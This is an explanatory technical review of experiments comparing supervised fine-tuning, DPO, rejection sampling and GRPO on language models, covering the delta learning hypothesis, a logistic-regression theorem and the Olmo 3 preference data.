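In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning with DPO on GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The model's main task was to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing, with 283,011 labelled examples for training and 40,430 for evaluation. For DPO, they used the correct label as the chosen response and the wrong label as the rejected one.

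| Training | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT for 10 epochs | 89.87 |
| DPO for 10 epochs | 89.46 |
| SFT for 3 epochs, then DPO for 10 | 89.77 |
| SFT for 9 epochs, then DPO for 6 | 90.05 |

DPO from scratch nearly matched SFT. Adding DPO after nine epochs of SFT gave a slightly better result than either method alone, but adding it after three epochs did not beat SFT. Feng and Yang ran each configuration once and treat the differences as descriptive. With this many evaluation questions, sampling error alone is about 0.15 points. They tuned DPO's learning rate on a model that had already finished SFT, so that rate may be too low for DPO from scratch.

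A larger problem is that the two losses are almost the same on this task. The DPO loss that Feng and Yang give leaves out the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\log P(y_w)-\log P(y_l))\big)$$

With only two labels, $P(y_w)+P(y_l)=1$, so $P(y_w)=\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the difference between their log-probabilities. The SFT loss is therefore $-\log\sigma(m)$ and the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$, so they are identical at $\beta=1$. SFT already lowers the wrong label's probability, because any probability the correct label gains must come from the wrong one.

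Feng and Yang used $\beta=0.2$, which makes the training signal fade more slowly under DPO than under SFT. When the model gives the correct label a probability of 99.3%, the weight on an example is 0.007 under SFT and 0.27 under DPO before multiplying by $\beta$. They note that the preference signal closely resembles the supervised one here. The close result is therefore weak evidence about open-ended writing, where a model can make a good response more likely without making any particular bad one less likely.

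Their other task, continuing Shakespeare's sonnets, had a real contrast between the chosen response, which was Shakespeare's own text, and the rejected one, which was GPT-2's attempt. After SFT, DPO on 97 pairs raised chrF, a measure of overlap with the original text, by 0.19 points, and DPO on 65 pairs from unseen sonnets raised it by 0.28. Using 325 pairs from those same 65 sonnets brought no improvement. The evaluation set had just 12 poems, and the SFT model's score varied with a standard deviation of 0.28 between random seeds, so the experiment is too small and noisy to show whether the contrast helps.

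### Why imitating selected answers can work

The chosen responses discussed so far came from people or stronger models. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), the model being trained generates them. A developer samples many answers from the model, keeps those that pass a check, and runs SFT on them. A model can improve this way even though it is imitating its own answers.

A model that answers a mathematics problem correctly 30% of the time might give three correct answers in a sample of ten. Training it on all ten teaches it to be right 30% of the time, as it already is, but training it on only the three correct answers teaches it to be right every time. The improvement comes from checking the answers, which provides the same information as labeling the other seven as rejected.

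Best-of-N selection works the same way. If a model is right 30% of the time and the check is accurate, the best of two answers is correct 51% of the time, the best of four 76%, and the best of sixteen 99.7%. SFT on the best of four would thus train the model to imitate answers that are right more than twice as often as its own.

The gradients show how close this is to learning from pairs. Let $g_+$ be the average gradient of the log-probability over the model's correct answers, and $g_-$ the average over its wrong ones. The gradient averages to zero over all of a model's own answers, as in the derivation for online DPO, so

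$$0.3\,g_+ + 0.7\,g_- = 0$$

Now let $d=g_+-g_-$, the average direction in which DPO first pushes when each pair has one correct and one wrong answer from the model. Solving the two equations gives

$$g_+=0.7\,d,\qquad g_-=-0.3\,d$$

Raising the probability of correct answers and lowering that of wrong ones move the model in the same direction on average. The correct answer contributes 70% of the update from a pair and the wrong answer contributes 30%. For a prompt that the model answers correctly with probability $p$, the correct answer's share is $1-p$ and the wrong answer's share is $p$. If the model is right 90% of the time, 90% of the update comes from the wrong answer, because training on another correct answer changes the model little when it already usually answers correctly.

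This result holds only for the first step and only on average over many samples. With few samples, SFT also raises the probability of the kept answers' incidental wording, while in a pair, any opening that the two answers share cancels out. After the first step, the samples no longer represent what the model writes, so further epochs on them may make it memorise particular answers without correcting its current mistakes.

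The argument also holds only if the trained model wrote the candidates, because the best answer from a much weaker model could still be worse than what the trained model usually writes.

### Rejection sampling against a method that uses failures

*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) reports the most carefully controlled recent test. It compares RFT with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that learns from both good and bad samples. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt, then weights each answer by its score minus the group's average score, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In the example with three correct answers out of ten, each correct answer has a weight of +1.53 and each wrong answer has a weight of −0.65.

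The task was to apply a series of filters and operations to a range of integers and give one integer as the answer, which a program could check. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 100 easy prompts, on 100 prompts of mixed difficulty, and on the 73 mixed prompts that the model answered correctly only some of the time. For RFT, the base model generated 192 answers per prompt before training, and Chaudhry kept all the correct ones except exact duplicates. GRPO sampled new answers from the current model at each of its 300 steps. The table gives accuracy on 300 new problems, averaged over three runs. The base model scored 67.3%.

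| Training prompts | RFT (%) | GRPO (%) | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 (4.8 to 12.1) |
| Mixed | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 (4.8 to 13.7) |
| Sometimes correct | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 (6.7 to 15.1) |

Both methods started from the same model and used the same prompts and checker. On the easy and mixed prompts, each also had 19,200 sampled answers. Chaudhry tried nine combinations of learning rate and number of epochs for RFT on each set of prompts, but only one recipe for GRPO. Poor tuning of RFT is therefore unlikely to explain the result. The GRPO-trained models gave longer answers and hit the length limit more often, which counted as an error, so GRPO's scores may be too low.

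But RFT hardly improved on the base model, and Chaudhry lists reasons why this version of RFT may be weak. It kept every correct answer, so easy prompts dominated its training data. Only 595 of the 7,961 answers kept from the mixed prompts were to hard prompts. By the calculation above, correct answers to easy prompts provide the smallest push. When GRPO trained on the mixed prompts, it made most of its gain on hard problems, reaching 58.0% on them compared with the base model's 29.0%.

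The age of the samples also matters. Chaudhry ran a version of RFT that sampled new answers from the updated model in three rounds. It scored 70.1%, closing 3.2 points, or about 30%, of GRPO's 10.9-point lead on those prompts. This gain is uncertain, because testing the same model on another machine can change its score by up to 2.3 points. The other 70% of the lead combines the effects of GRPO's learning from wrong answers, its 300 rounds of fresh samples instead of three, its higher learning rate and its larger number of samples. Chaudhry also cites Xiong and colleagues (2025) and Samineni and colleagues (2025), who found that filtered methods that resample at every iteration performed about as well as GRPO.

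The results therefore show that GRPO beats one-off RFT on this task, but not how much of its lead comes from training on wrong answers. Neither method taught the model to solve many new problems. With 64 attempts at each problem, the base model solved 98% of a sample of 100, slightly more than the GRPO models. GRPO made the model much more likely to succeed on a single attempt, as one would expect if training mainly selects among answers the model can already write.

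### Recalling facts with four training methods

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, added DPO to this kind of comparison. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B to answer factual questions without writing out any reasoning. Test questions never asked about a fact from the training set. For DPO, the chosen response was the correct answer from the dataset, and the rejected one was the most frequent wrong answer among 16 samples from the starting model. RFT sampled five new answers to each question in every round, for up to 15 rounds, and trained on one correct answer where there was one. These are the average accuracies of the three models on three question sets:

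| Method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 24.8 | 20.5 |
| SFT | 57.3 | 26.2 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 57.5 | 25.5 | 21.2 |
| RFT | 59.5 | 29.7 | 24.9 |
| GRPO | 65.2 | 39.1 | 27.1 |

No method helped much on a fourth set, SimpleQA. Yang and colleagues attribute GRPO's advantage to combining fresh samples with learning from wrong answers, since RFT has only the first and DPO only the second.

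However, DPO's weak test results don't show that contrast fails to generalise, because the model had hardly learned its training data. On Natural Questions, DPO barely changed accuracy even on the training questions, although each pair contained the correct answer. Either the training was too weak, or it widened the gap between the two answers without making the correct one the model's first choice.

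RFT and GRPO are easier to compare because both trained the model on its own answers. On a training set of 10,000 questions, RFT could sample up to 750,000 answers, while GRPO sampled 400,000 over eight epochs. GRPO still scored 9.4 points higher on Natural Questions. But it sampled from a more recent version of the model, so here too the advantage could come from using wrong answers, from fresher samples, or from both.

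Fresh samples may be so useful because they let a model learn from questions it initially fails to answer. Yang and colleagues ran GRPO only on questions for which the starting model had given no correct answer in 128 attempts. This recovered 83% of the gain from the full dataset, because correct answers occasionally appeared during training and GRPO then reinforced them. One-off RFT would have had almost nothing to learn from on these questions.

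According to Chaudhry's summary, Zhu and colleagues (2025) separated the two signals more directly by training some models only to reinforce correct samples and others only to penalise wrong ones. Reinforcing correct samples raised the chance of success on a single attempt but lowered it when the model had many attempts. Penalising wrong samples alone often matched GRPO. A likely explanation is that imitation concentrates probability on the particular answers in the training data, while a penalty allows probability to shift to any other answer.

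## Learning from pairs in which both responses are weak

In the experiments with rejection sampling, the model at least learned to imitate correct answers. Geng and colleagues study a harder case, in which the chosen response is no better than what the model would write itself. If DPO still improves the model, the improvement must come from the contrast between the chosen and rejected responses.

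Yao and colleagues (2024) trained models on pairs of wrong answers in which one answer was closer to the truth, and the models improved on some tasks.

### The hypothesis

Let $\mu(x,y)$ be the utility of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. It can stand for human preference or for anything else a developer wants to increase. The delta learning hypothesis is that there are natural preference pairs, with $\mu(x,y_w) > \mu(x,y_l)$, that meet two conditions:

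1. **Low absolute utility.** The chosen response is no better than the trained model's current capability, so SFT on it hurts or at best does not help.
2. **Extrapolated gain.** Preference tuning on the pair improves the model beyond the utility of the chosen response.

This is a claim that such pairs exist, so one convincing dataset would establish it, even if DPO fails on others. The second condition is easy to meet if the model is already better than the chosen response, because any improvement takes it further beyond that response. The size of the gains therefore matters more than whether there are any.

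### UltraFeedback without its strongest models

In their first test, Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model rated above 1100 on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between two models' answers. This excluded GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo and left Vicuna-33B, rated 1091, as the highest-rated model in the dataset. They then trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct (rated 1103) and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (1176), either with SFT on the chosen responses or with DPO on the pairs. MATH, in the table below, is a set of competition mathematics problems.

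| Model | Training | LC-AE2 | IFEval | MATH | GSM8K | Average of 8 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | None | 18.7 | 76.5 | 39.6 | 75.7 | 57.8 |
| Llama 3B | SFT | 12.3 | 68.0 | 34.3 | 73.2 | 54.0 |
| Llama 3B | DPO | 22.4 | 76.2 | 42.2 | 76.4 | 59.0 |
| Llama 8B | None | 24.9 | 78.2 | 43.0 | 83.7 | 63.9 |
| Llama 8B | SFT | 8.9 | 59.9 | 34.6 | 77.9 | 56.1 |
| Llama 8B | DPO | 26.3 | 81.1 | 43.9 | 83.9 | 64.5 |

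SFT on the chosen responses lowers the 8B model's score by 7.8 points, while DPO on the same pairs raises it by 0.6. The loss is clear, but IFEval accounts for more than half of the small gain, and DPO lowers scores on two of the eight benchmarks. The 3B model's gain of 1.2 points is slightly more convincing.

The responses in this dataset are weak, but the labels came from a strong judge, GPT-4. Each chosen response was also the best available for its prompt, and some may have been better than what the 3B model would have written, since Vicuna's rating is only 12 points lower than that model's.

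### Three bold headers preferred over two

In the next experiment, Geng and colleagues made quality unambiguous by defining it as the number of bold section headers in a response. They had Llama 3.2 3B Instruct write responses with an exact number of headers, checked the counts with a program, and trained the same model on 16,384 examples. The test prompts asked for bold sections without giving a number.

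| Training | Headers in chosen | Headers in rejected | Headers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

The model normally writes about six headers. SFT on responses with three headers reduces the number to 4.4, but DPO raises it to 81.1 when the chosen response has three headers and the rejected response has two. The controls show that the direction of the difference causes the increase. Reversing the pairs lowers the number to 1.1, below the count in either response, and pairs with equal numbers of headers leave it almost unchanged.

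In Geng and colleagues' example, the model before DPO answers a question about graph theory under five sensible headers. After DPO, its answer contains 89 pieces of bold text, most of them single words. The new answer scores far higher on the experiment's measure, although no reader would want it.

When the chosen response has three headers and the rejected one has two, the pair shows only that more headers are better, not that three is the right number. A general habit of using bold text also makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. SFT on the chosen responses, by contrast, trains the model toward three headers. The experiment is an extreme case of DPO amplifying whatever separates the two responses.

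The result also counts against Pan and colleagues' claim that a DPO step doesn't change the probability of responses that are missing from the data. No training response had dozens of headers, yet such responses became typical after training.

But the figure of 81.1 probably overstates how far DPO usually overshoots, because Geng and colleagues tried several learning rates and values of $\beta$ and kept the best on a validation set. SFT overshot too, and training on responses with nine headers led to an average of 24.6. They do not explain why, though a few answers with far more headers than the rest might have raised the average.

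### The model's own answers preferred over a smaller model's

To test quality in general, Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with its own answers to 50,000 prompts as the chosen responses and answers from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct as the rejected ones. Both models picked the most probable token at every step. This design needs no judge, and it guarantees that no chosen response is better than what the trained model can already write.

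The model's average over the eight benchmarks changed as follows:

| Training | Average | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9 | – |
| SFT on its own answers | 62.7 | −1.2 |
| DPO, own answers over the 3B model's | 64.3 | +0.4 |
| DPO, the 3B model's answers over its own | 63.2 | −0.7 |

A gain of 0.4 points could easily be noise. The largest improvement, 1.8 points on IFEval, is about one standard error for a test with 541 prompts. But seven of the eight benchmarks improved, and Geng and colleagues used only GSM8K to choose the training settings. The reversed pairs are better evidence, because they contain the same texts and swapping the labels made a difference of 1.1 points.

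A gain from DPO fits Won and colleagues' theory, which covers roughly this situation. The fall under SFT is harder to explain, because the model was trained on its own answers. Geng and colleagues suggest that it overfitted to those answers and lost some of its broader ability.

### Matching the Tülu 3 data with two small models

In a practical test, Geng and colleagues replaced the preference data for Tülu 3, for which GPT-4o's scoring alone had cost about 10,000 US dollars. They kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which Pan and colleagues also trained. Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct generated every chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct every rejected one. Generating the data took about 6% of the original computation. Geng and colleagues also tried two weaker generator pairs.

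| Model | MATH | GSM8K | LC-AE2 | IFEval | Average of 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 41.6 | 66.2 | 7.2 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.6 | 75.7 | 18.7 | 76.5 | 55.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 63.1 | 77.7 | 17.8 | 64.0 | 57.5 |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT | 31.2 | 76.0 | 12.2 | 71.3 | 57.2 |
| + DPO, Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 39.9 | 79.8 | 15.8 | 72.5 | 59.3 |
| + DPO, Llama 3B over 1B | 40.9 | 81.5 | 24.9 | 75.0 | 61.1 |
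| + DPO, Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 42.6 | 83.4 | 36.1 | 78.6 | 63.4 |
| + DPO, original Tülu 3 data | 42.6 | 84.2 | 32.8 | 80.4 | 63.0 |

The best weak dataset raises the average from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. The 0.4 difference means little, because Geng and colleagues tuned the learning rate, $\beta$ and number of pairs for each dataset, then reported the best of five random seeds for their best setup. The developers of Tülu 3 also picked the best of several seeds. The result is best treated as a tie, which is still remarkable because GPT-4o rated the original chosen responses 4.44 out of 5 on average and the Qwen 3B responses only 3.98.

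Qwen 2.5 3B, however, has a slightly higher overall average than the trained model and scores twice as high on MATH, so some of the trained model's improvement in math may have come from imitation. Imitation doesn't explain the gain on IFEval, where the trained model rose from 71.3 to 78.6 even though Qwen 2.5 3B scores only 64.0.

The other two pairs are cleaner tests. Qwen 1.5B scores 11.4 points lower on average than the trained model, but DPO on its responses still raised the trained model's average by 2.1 points. About 40% of the total gain came from MATH, the only benchmark where Qwen 1.5B is clearly better than the trained model. The other ten benchmarks improved by a little over one point on average.

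For the Llama pair, Geng and Lambert (2026) also report GSM8K scores in *Research in the Wild*. The trained model starts at 76.0%. SFT on the 3B model's answers lowers its score to 70.3%, and SFT on the 1B model's answers lowers it to 46.4%, close to the 1B model's own 44.4%. DPO on the two sets together raises it to 81.5%, so the difference between the sets is useful even though imitating either one lowers the score.

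These results conflict with Pan and colleagues' view that DPO is unlikely to produce a model much better than its chosen responses. On LC-AE2, the benchmark where they found the largest effect of chosen quality, Qwen 3B scores 17.8 and the model trained on its responses scores 36.1. The same starting model reached 36.5 when trained on Pan and colleagues' best chosen responses paired with their worst rejected ones.

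The comparison is loose, because Geng and colleagues had up to 265,000 prompts instead of 42,000 and tuned more heavily. They also divided each log-ratio by the response length, so their $\beta$ of 5 or 10 corresponds to roughly 0.01 in the standard formula for a 700-token response. Their weak datasets also give some support to the quality view, since the LC-AE2 score is only 15.8 when Qwen 1.5B writes the chosen responses.

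Several checks suggest that the result does not depend on one particular setup. GPT-4o preferred the larger model's response in 80.5% of pairs, in agreement with the rule that this response is better, and training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average of 62.9. Training with SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, gave 62.4. The same recipe raised OLMo 2 7B from 50.0 to 55.0, while training on that model's original preference data gave 54.8. The method was later adopted for Olmo 3.

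### What separates the two responses

Geng and colleagues read some of the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs and found that the chosen responses were better in different ways. Some had a correct answer where the rejected response was wrong, some gave more detail, and some explained their reasoning where the rejected response gave only a final answer.

The rejected responses were also longer, averaging 777 tokens compared with 709 for the chosen ones. When Qwen 1.5B and 0.5B wrote the pairs, the rejected responses averaged 1,318 tokens and the chosen ones 777. One suspected reason is that very small models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit. If so, part of the contrast only teaches the trained model to avoid a fault it may rarely have.

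The model that writes the chosen responses can also be worse in some respects than the one that writes the rejected responses. DPO on the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs lowered the trained model's average score for resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to get around its safety training) from 90.1 to 74.7, while DPO on the original Tülu 3 data lowered it to 79.1. Qwen 3B itself scores 57.6 and Qwen 1.5B scores 71.1, so preferring the 3B responses may have taught the model to be less resistant. But Llama 3B is harder to jailbreak than Llama 1B, and DPO on their pairs also lowered the score, to 82.0. Geng and colleagues think the prompts, which all these datasets share, are probably part of the cause.

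### Twenty-one generator pairs

Geng and colleagues tested how much the size of the gap between chosen and rejected responses matters. They built a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairs of the seven Qwen 2.5 models, which range from 0.5B to 72B parameters. The larger model in each pair always wrote the chosen response. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from each model on a scale from 1 to 5, and the gap is the difference between the two models' mean scores.

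The trained model's average performance rises with the gap up to about 0.55 points and then levels off. The original Tülu 3 data follows the same pattern, although its developers made it very differently. The Tülu 3 data and the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs all have gaps above 0.55, which would explain why they led to nearly the same result.

Wider gaps tend to come with better chosen responses here too, so the overall trend can't separate their effects. The pairs in which the 72B model wrote the chosen response are more useful, because chosen quality is constant across them and can't explain differences in the results. With these pairs, DPO made the model worse when the rejected responses came from the 14B or 32B model, but improved it when they came from any of the smaller models.

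In both harmful runs, training made both the chosen and the rejected responses less likely, a case of likelihood displacement. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is especially damaging when both responses are much better than the trained model's own, because training then makes good behaviour less likely. But training with the 32B model's responses as chosen and the 14B model's as rejected did no harm, so this cannot be the complete explanation.

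They also grouped the datasets by the model that wrote the chosen responses and compared the best DPO result in each group with SFT on the same model's responses. SFT helped only when the responses came from a model stronger than the one being trained, and the gain grew with that model's strength. DPO helped in every group. Its gain was smaller with chosen responses from Qwen 1.5B, but from 3B upwards, better chosen responses made little difference. DPO with the 3B model's responses beat SFT on the 72B model's.

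Only one dataset has chosen responses from the 1.5B model, while two have responses from the 3B model and six from the 72B model, so taking the best result in each group favours the larger models. Because the gains level off despite this advantage, the finding that chosen quality stops mattering is probably sound. The low result for the 1.5B model is less certain because it comes from a single dataset.

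The comparison with SFT is less fair. Tülu-3-8B-SFT had already been through SFT on human and GPT-4o responses, as Geng and colleagues point out, so further SFT had less to add. Their average also gives only one eleventh of the weight to LC-AE2, the benchmark on which Pan and colleagues found that SFT achieves most of DPO's gain.

The effects of chosen quality ($a$ in the first section's algebra) and of the gap ($b$) both vary in these experiments. Chosen quality matters until it reaches the trained model's level, and the gap matters until it reaches about half a point.

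### Tests by other researchers

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, repeated the experiment with a newer model, Qwen3-8B. They used 7,473 mathematics problems from GSM8K and three generator pairs whose models all performed worse than the trained one. DPO on each pair raised the average over four benchmarks, which was 72.5 before training:

| Chosen and rejected responses from | Average after DPO |
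|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B and 1B | 73.3 |
| Qwen3 4B and 1.7B | 74.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B and 1.5B | 77.2 |

The labels were noisy. In most pairs, the final answers did not show which response was better, usually because both were wrong. When exactly one answer was right, it came from the larger model only about two thirds of the time.

Sun and colleagues also trained the model to answer questions by searching for information. SFT on the Qwen3 4B responses made the model worse, while preference tuning on the pairs improved it. They used ORPO for the preference tuning because DPO had damaged the format of the model's answers. ORPO adds an SFT term to the preference loss, so the improvement may not come from the contrast alone.

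Not every generator pair helps. Sun and colleagues found one family of search models that made results worse, and *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines failed replications.

*Decomposing the Delta* reports that when one model wrote both responses to a mathematics problem, DPO brought a small gain even from pairs in which the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected answer was right. The gain therefore did not come from learning to prefer correct final answers.

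### Why two poor teachers can improve a better student

The three-response example in the section on DPO and imitation showed how the ratio between two poor sets of responses can favour good ones. Geng and colleagues prove a related result for logistic regression, a simple method for sorting inputs into two groups.

Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. A model is a list of $d$ weights, $\theta$, and it assigns label 1 if the weighted sum $\langle\theta,x\rangle$ is positive and label 0 otherwise. The true labels come from a model $\theta^*$ with length 1. A model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its weights and $\theta^*$. It is 100% at 0°, 80% at 36°, and 50% at 90°.

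There is a student, $\theta_0$, and two teachers, of which $\theta_c$ is more accurate than $\theta_r$. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of their angles to $\theta^*$, so that a higher value means a more accurate model. Both teachers label every input, and the student learns to prefer the better teacher's label $y_c$ over the worse teacher's label $y_r$, with the loss $-(\log p(y_c\mid x)-\log p(y_r\mid x))$. The argument then has six steps:

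1. If the teachers agree on an input, the two terms cancel and the student learns nothing. If they disagree, the student's weights move in proportion to $(y_c-y_r)\,x$. The student's own prediction drops out.
2. Averaged over all inputs, the weights move in the direction $v=\theta_c/\|\theta_c\|-\theta_r/\|\theta_r\|$, the difference between the two teachers.
3. The part of $v$ that points towards the truth has size $\alpha_c-\alpha_r$. This is positive whenever the chosen teacher is the better one, even if both are worse than chance.
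4. The rest of $v$ comes from the teachers' errors and could make the student's own errors worse. Let $e_0$ and $e_v$ be the parts of the student's weights (scaled to length 1) and of $v$ that are at right angles to the truth. A small step along $v$ improves the student if
$$\kappa=(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0\,\langle e_0,e_v\rangle>0$$
The first term is the useful signal, which shrinks as the student approaches perfect accuracy. The second is the harm from errors that the teachers' difference shares with the student.
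5. In high dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to a right angle. If the teachers' errors are random, $\langle e_0,e_v\rangle$ is therefore close to zero and the useful signal wins. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of teacher pairs meet the condition once $d$ exceeds 2,000.
6. Training has to stop in time. A small error at right angles to the student's weights hardly changes their direction, but errors build up with every step. Eventually the weights point along $v$ itself, which may be a poor model.

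The theorem combines these steps with a bound on the randomness from small-batch training. It shows that a student trained for the right number of steps will, with high probability, end up more accurate than it began.

### How large the gain is

When $d$ is very large, we can work out the outcome of the example with accuracies of 80%, 70% and 60% geometrically. The first two rows below assume that all the models' errors are at right angles to each other. The last row changes one assumption, so that the weaker teacher makes the same kind of errors as the better one, only more of them.

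| Training | Accuracy at the best stopping point | Accuracy if training never stops |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the 70% teacher | 81.8% | 70.0% |
| Preferring the 70% teacher to the 60% one | 80.2% | 57.0% |
| The same, when the teachers share their errors | 87.4% | 85.0% |

Training on the contrast between unrelated teachers improves the student by only 0.2 percentage points. The best point to stop training is when the weights have moved by about a tenth of their original length. At twice that distance the gain is gone, and if training continues indefinitely, the student becomes worse than either teacher.

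In this setting, imitating the better teacher through SFT works better if training stops early, because the student and teacher have unrelated errors and partly correct each other. The theorem shows that contrast can be enough, but its high-dimensional case does not explain why SFT did so much harm in the experiments. SFT would do harm here if training ran too long, or if the teacher were worse than chance or shared the student's errors.

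The last row suggests that contrast has a real advantage when the two teachers share errors. Subtracting one teacher from the other removes most of these errors, and the difference points more accurately towards the truth than either teacher or the student. Two models of different sizes from the same family may share errors in this way, since they learn from similar data and the smaller one may fail in similar ways more often. The theorem does not cover this explanation, and nobody has shown that the errors of Qwen 3B and 1.5B overlap in this way.

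### What the theorem leaves out

The loss in the theorem has no reference model and no weight like DPO's $k$ that shrinks the updates. The theorem also allows only two labels, so they can't both lose probability, as the chosen and rejected responses can in a language model.

The theory also predicts that the gain keeps growing as the gap between the teachers widens, but Geng and colleagues note that this holds for language models only up to a point.

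The assumption that errors are random is the most doubtful. When the same two models write a whole dataset, any consistent difference between them, such as a phrase or format that one uses more often, recurs across the pairs and doesn't average out. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* is about biases of this kind.

Some experimental results support the need to stop in time. Geng and colleagues usually got slightly better results from training on part of their 264,806 pairs than on all of them. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ often made models trained on generated responses much worse, while $10^{-7}$ frequently gave the best results. Ordinary overfitting could also produce this pattern.

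## Reasoning models that no longer gain from imitation

A reasoning model writes out its working, often thousands of tokens long, before it gives a final answer. Developers usually teach this by running SFT on the written working, or traces, of stronger models. Two teams each found traces that made their reasoning model worse under SFT but improved it under DPO, with those traces as the chosen responses and a smaller model's traces as the rejected ones.

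### The preference data for Olmo 3 Think

The Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3 in two sizes, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, is trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Its SFT stage uses about 2.3 million examples, most of them with traces from QwQ-32B or DeepSeek-R1, two strong open reasoning models.

For DPO, the Olmo team followed Geng and colleagues in using a fixed pair of models to generate responses. Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one, both with reasoning traces. According to *Olmo 3*, having a judge rank answers from many models was less suitable here because few reasoning models made their traces public.

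The team removed chosen responses on unsuitable topics and those in which the model identified itself as another developer's product. It left the rejected responses unfiltered because errors in them might make the contrast more useful. Neither filter checks whether a chosen answer is correct.

The team then compared DPO on these pairs with further SFT on the chosen responses, starting from a development version of the 7B model:

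| Benchmark | Start | SFT on chosen | DPO | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 58.8 | 52.8 | 66.3 | 71.0 | 15.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 71.0 | 61.0 | 75.7 | 80.3 | 11.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.0 | 55.1 | 72.6 | 89.6 | 34.4 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 88.1 | 83.4 | 91.5 | 90.9 | 14.8 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 56.5 | 49.8 | 60.9 | 78.2 | 29.8 |
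| AGIEval (exam questions) | 76.4 | 73.9 | 79.7 | 90.2 | 59.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 45.1 | 40.2 | 48.4 | 64.7 | 27.2 |
| MMLU | 76.1 | 72.6 | 75.5 | 88.8 | 55.8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 83.9 | 80.2 | 82.8 | 90.6 | 41.5 |
| IFEval | 79.7 | 76.0 | 75.2 | 87.4 | 62.3 |
| Average | 70.3 | 64.5 | 72.9 | 83.2 | 35.1 |

SFT lowered all ten scores, by 5.8 points on average and by 10 or more on AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench. DPO raised the average by 2.6 points. It improved all four maths and programming scores by 3.4 to 7.5 points but lowered IFEval by 4.5.

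Most of these changes are too large to be evaluation noise. The team ran its benchmarks three times on each of 14 models and found standard deviations ranging from 0.2 points on MMLU to 1.5 on GPQA. If each score in the table comes from one run, the GPQA gain could be noise, but the maths and programming gains and the IFEval loss are all at least three times the expected error. Scores could also vary between training runs.

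### Why a stronger model's traces did harm

Qwen3-32B, which wrote the chosen responses here, beats the trained model on every benchmark in the table, by 13 points on average, so these responses are not weak in the way that Geng and colleagues' were. Geng and colleagues found that SFT helps when a stronger model wrote the responses, but here it did harm.

The Olmo team conjectures that the chosen responses were weaker than the data the model had imitated. That could be true even if QwQ-32B is no better than Qwen3-32B, because the team had checked much of the SFT data. It ran code from QwQ-32B against test cases, checked that answers to instruction-following prompts met their constraints, and kept only the responses that passed. The DPO filters did not include these checks.

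But nobody tested the conjecture, and the mix of prompts could also explain the drop. Mathematics and programming make up about two thirds of the original SFT data but only about a fifth of the prompts in the 200,000-pair version of the DPO data. Further SFT on such a mix could erode the mathematical and programming skills that the first round built, and scores on AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench did fall most.

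The learning rate may matter too. The final 7B model was trained with a rate of $8\times10^{-8}$ for DPO and $5\times10^{-5}$ for its original SFT, more than 600 times as high. If the extra SFT used a rate near the original one, it could have disturbed the model far more than DPO did. Running SFT on a fresh batch of the original kind of data, with the same settings as the extra SFT, would show whether the responses or the extra training caused the damage.

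### Evidence that the contrast helped Olmo 3

Since SFT on the chosen responses hurt performance, the rejected responses probably account for much of DPO's gain. Gentler SFT might have helped, however, so the SFT comparison alone is not conclusive.

The final 32B model gives better evidence. Before DPO, it scored 33.1 on PopQA, a set of factual questions, already above the 30.7 of Qwen3-32B, which wrote the chosen responses. DPO raised its score to 37.0. On LC-AE2, DPO raised it from 69.1 to 78.6, past Qwen3-32B's 75.6. Copying Qwen3-32B more closely would not obviously produce either result, though a change in length or style might still have contributed, particularly on LC-AE2.

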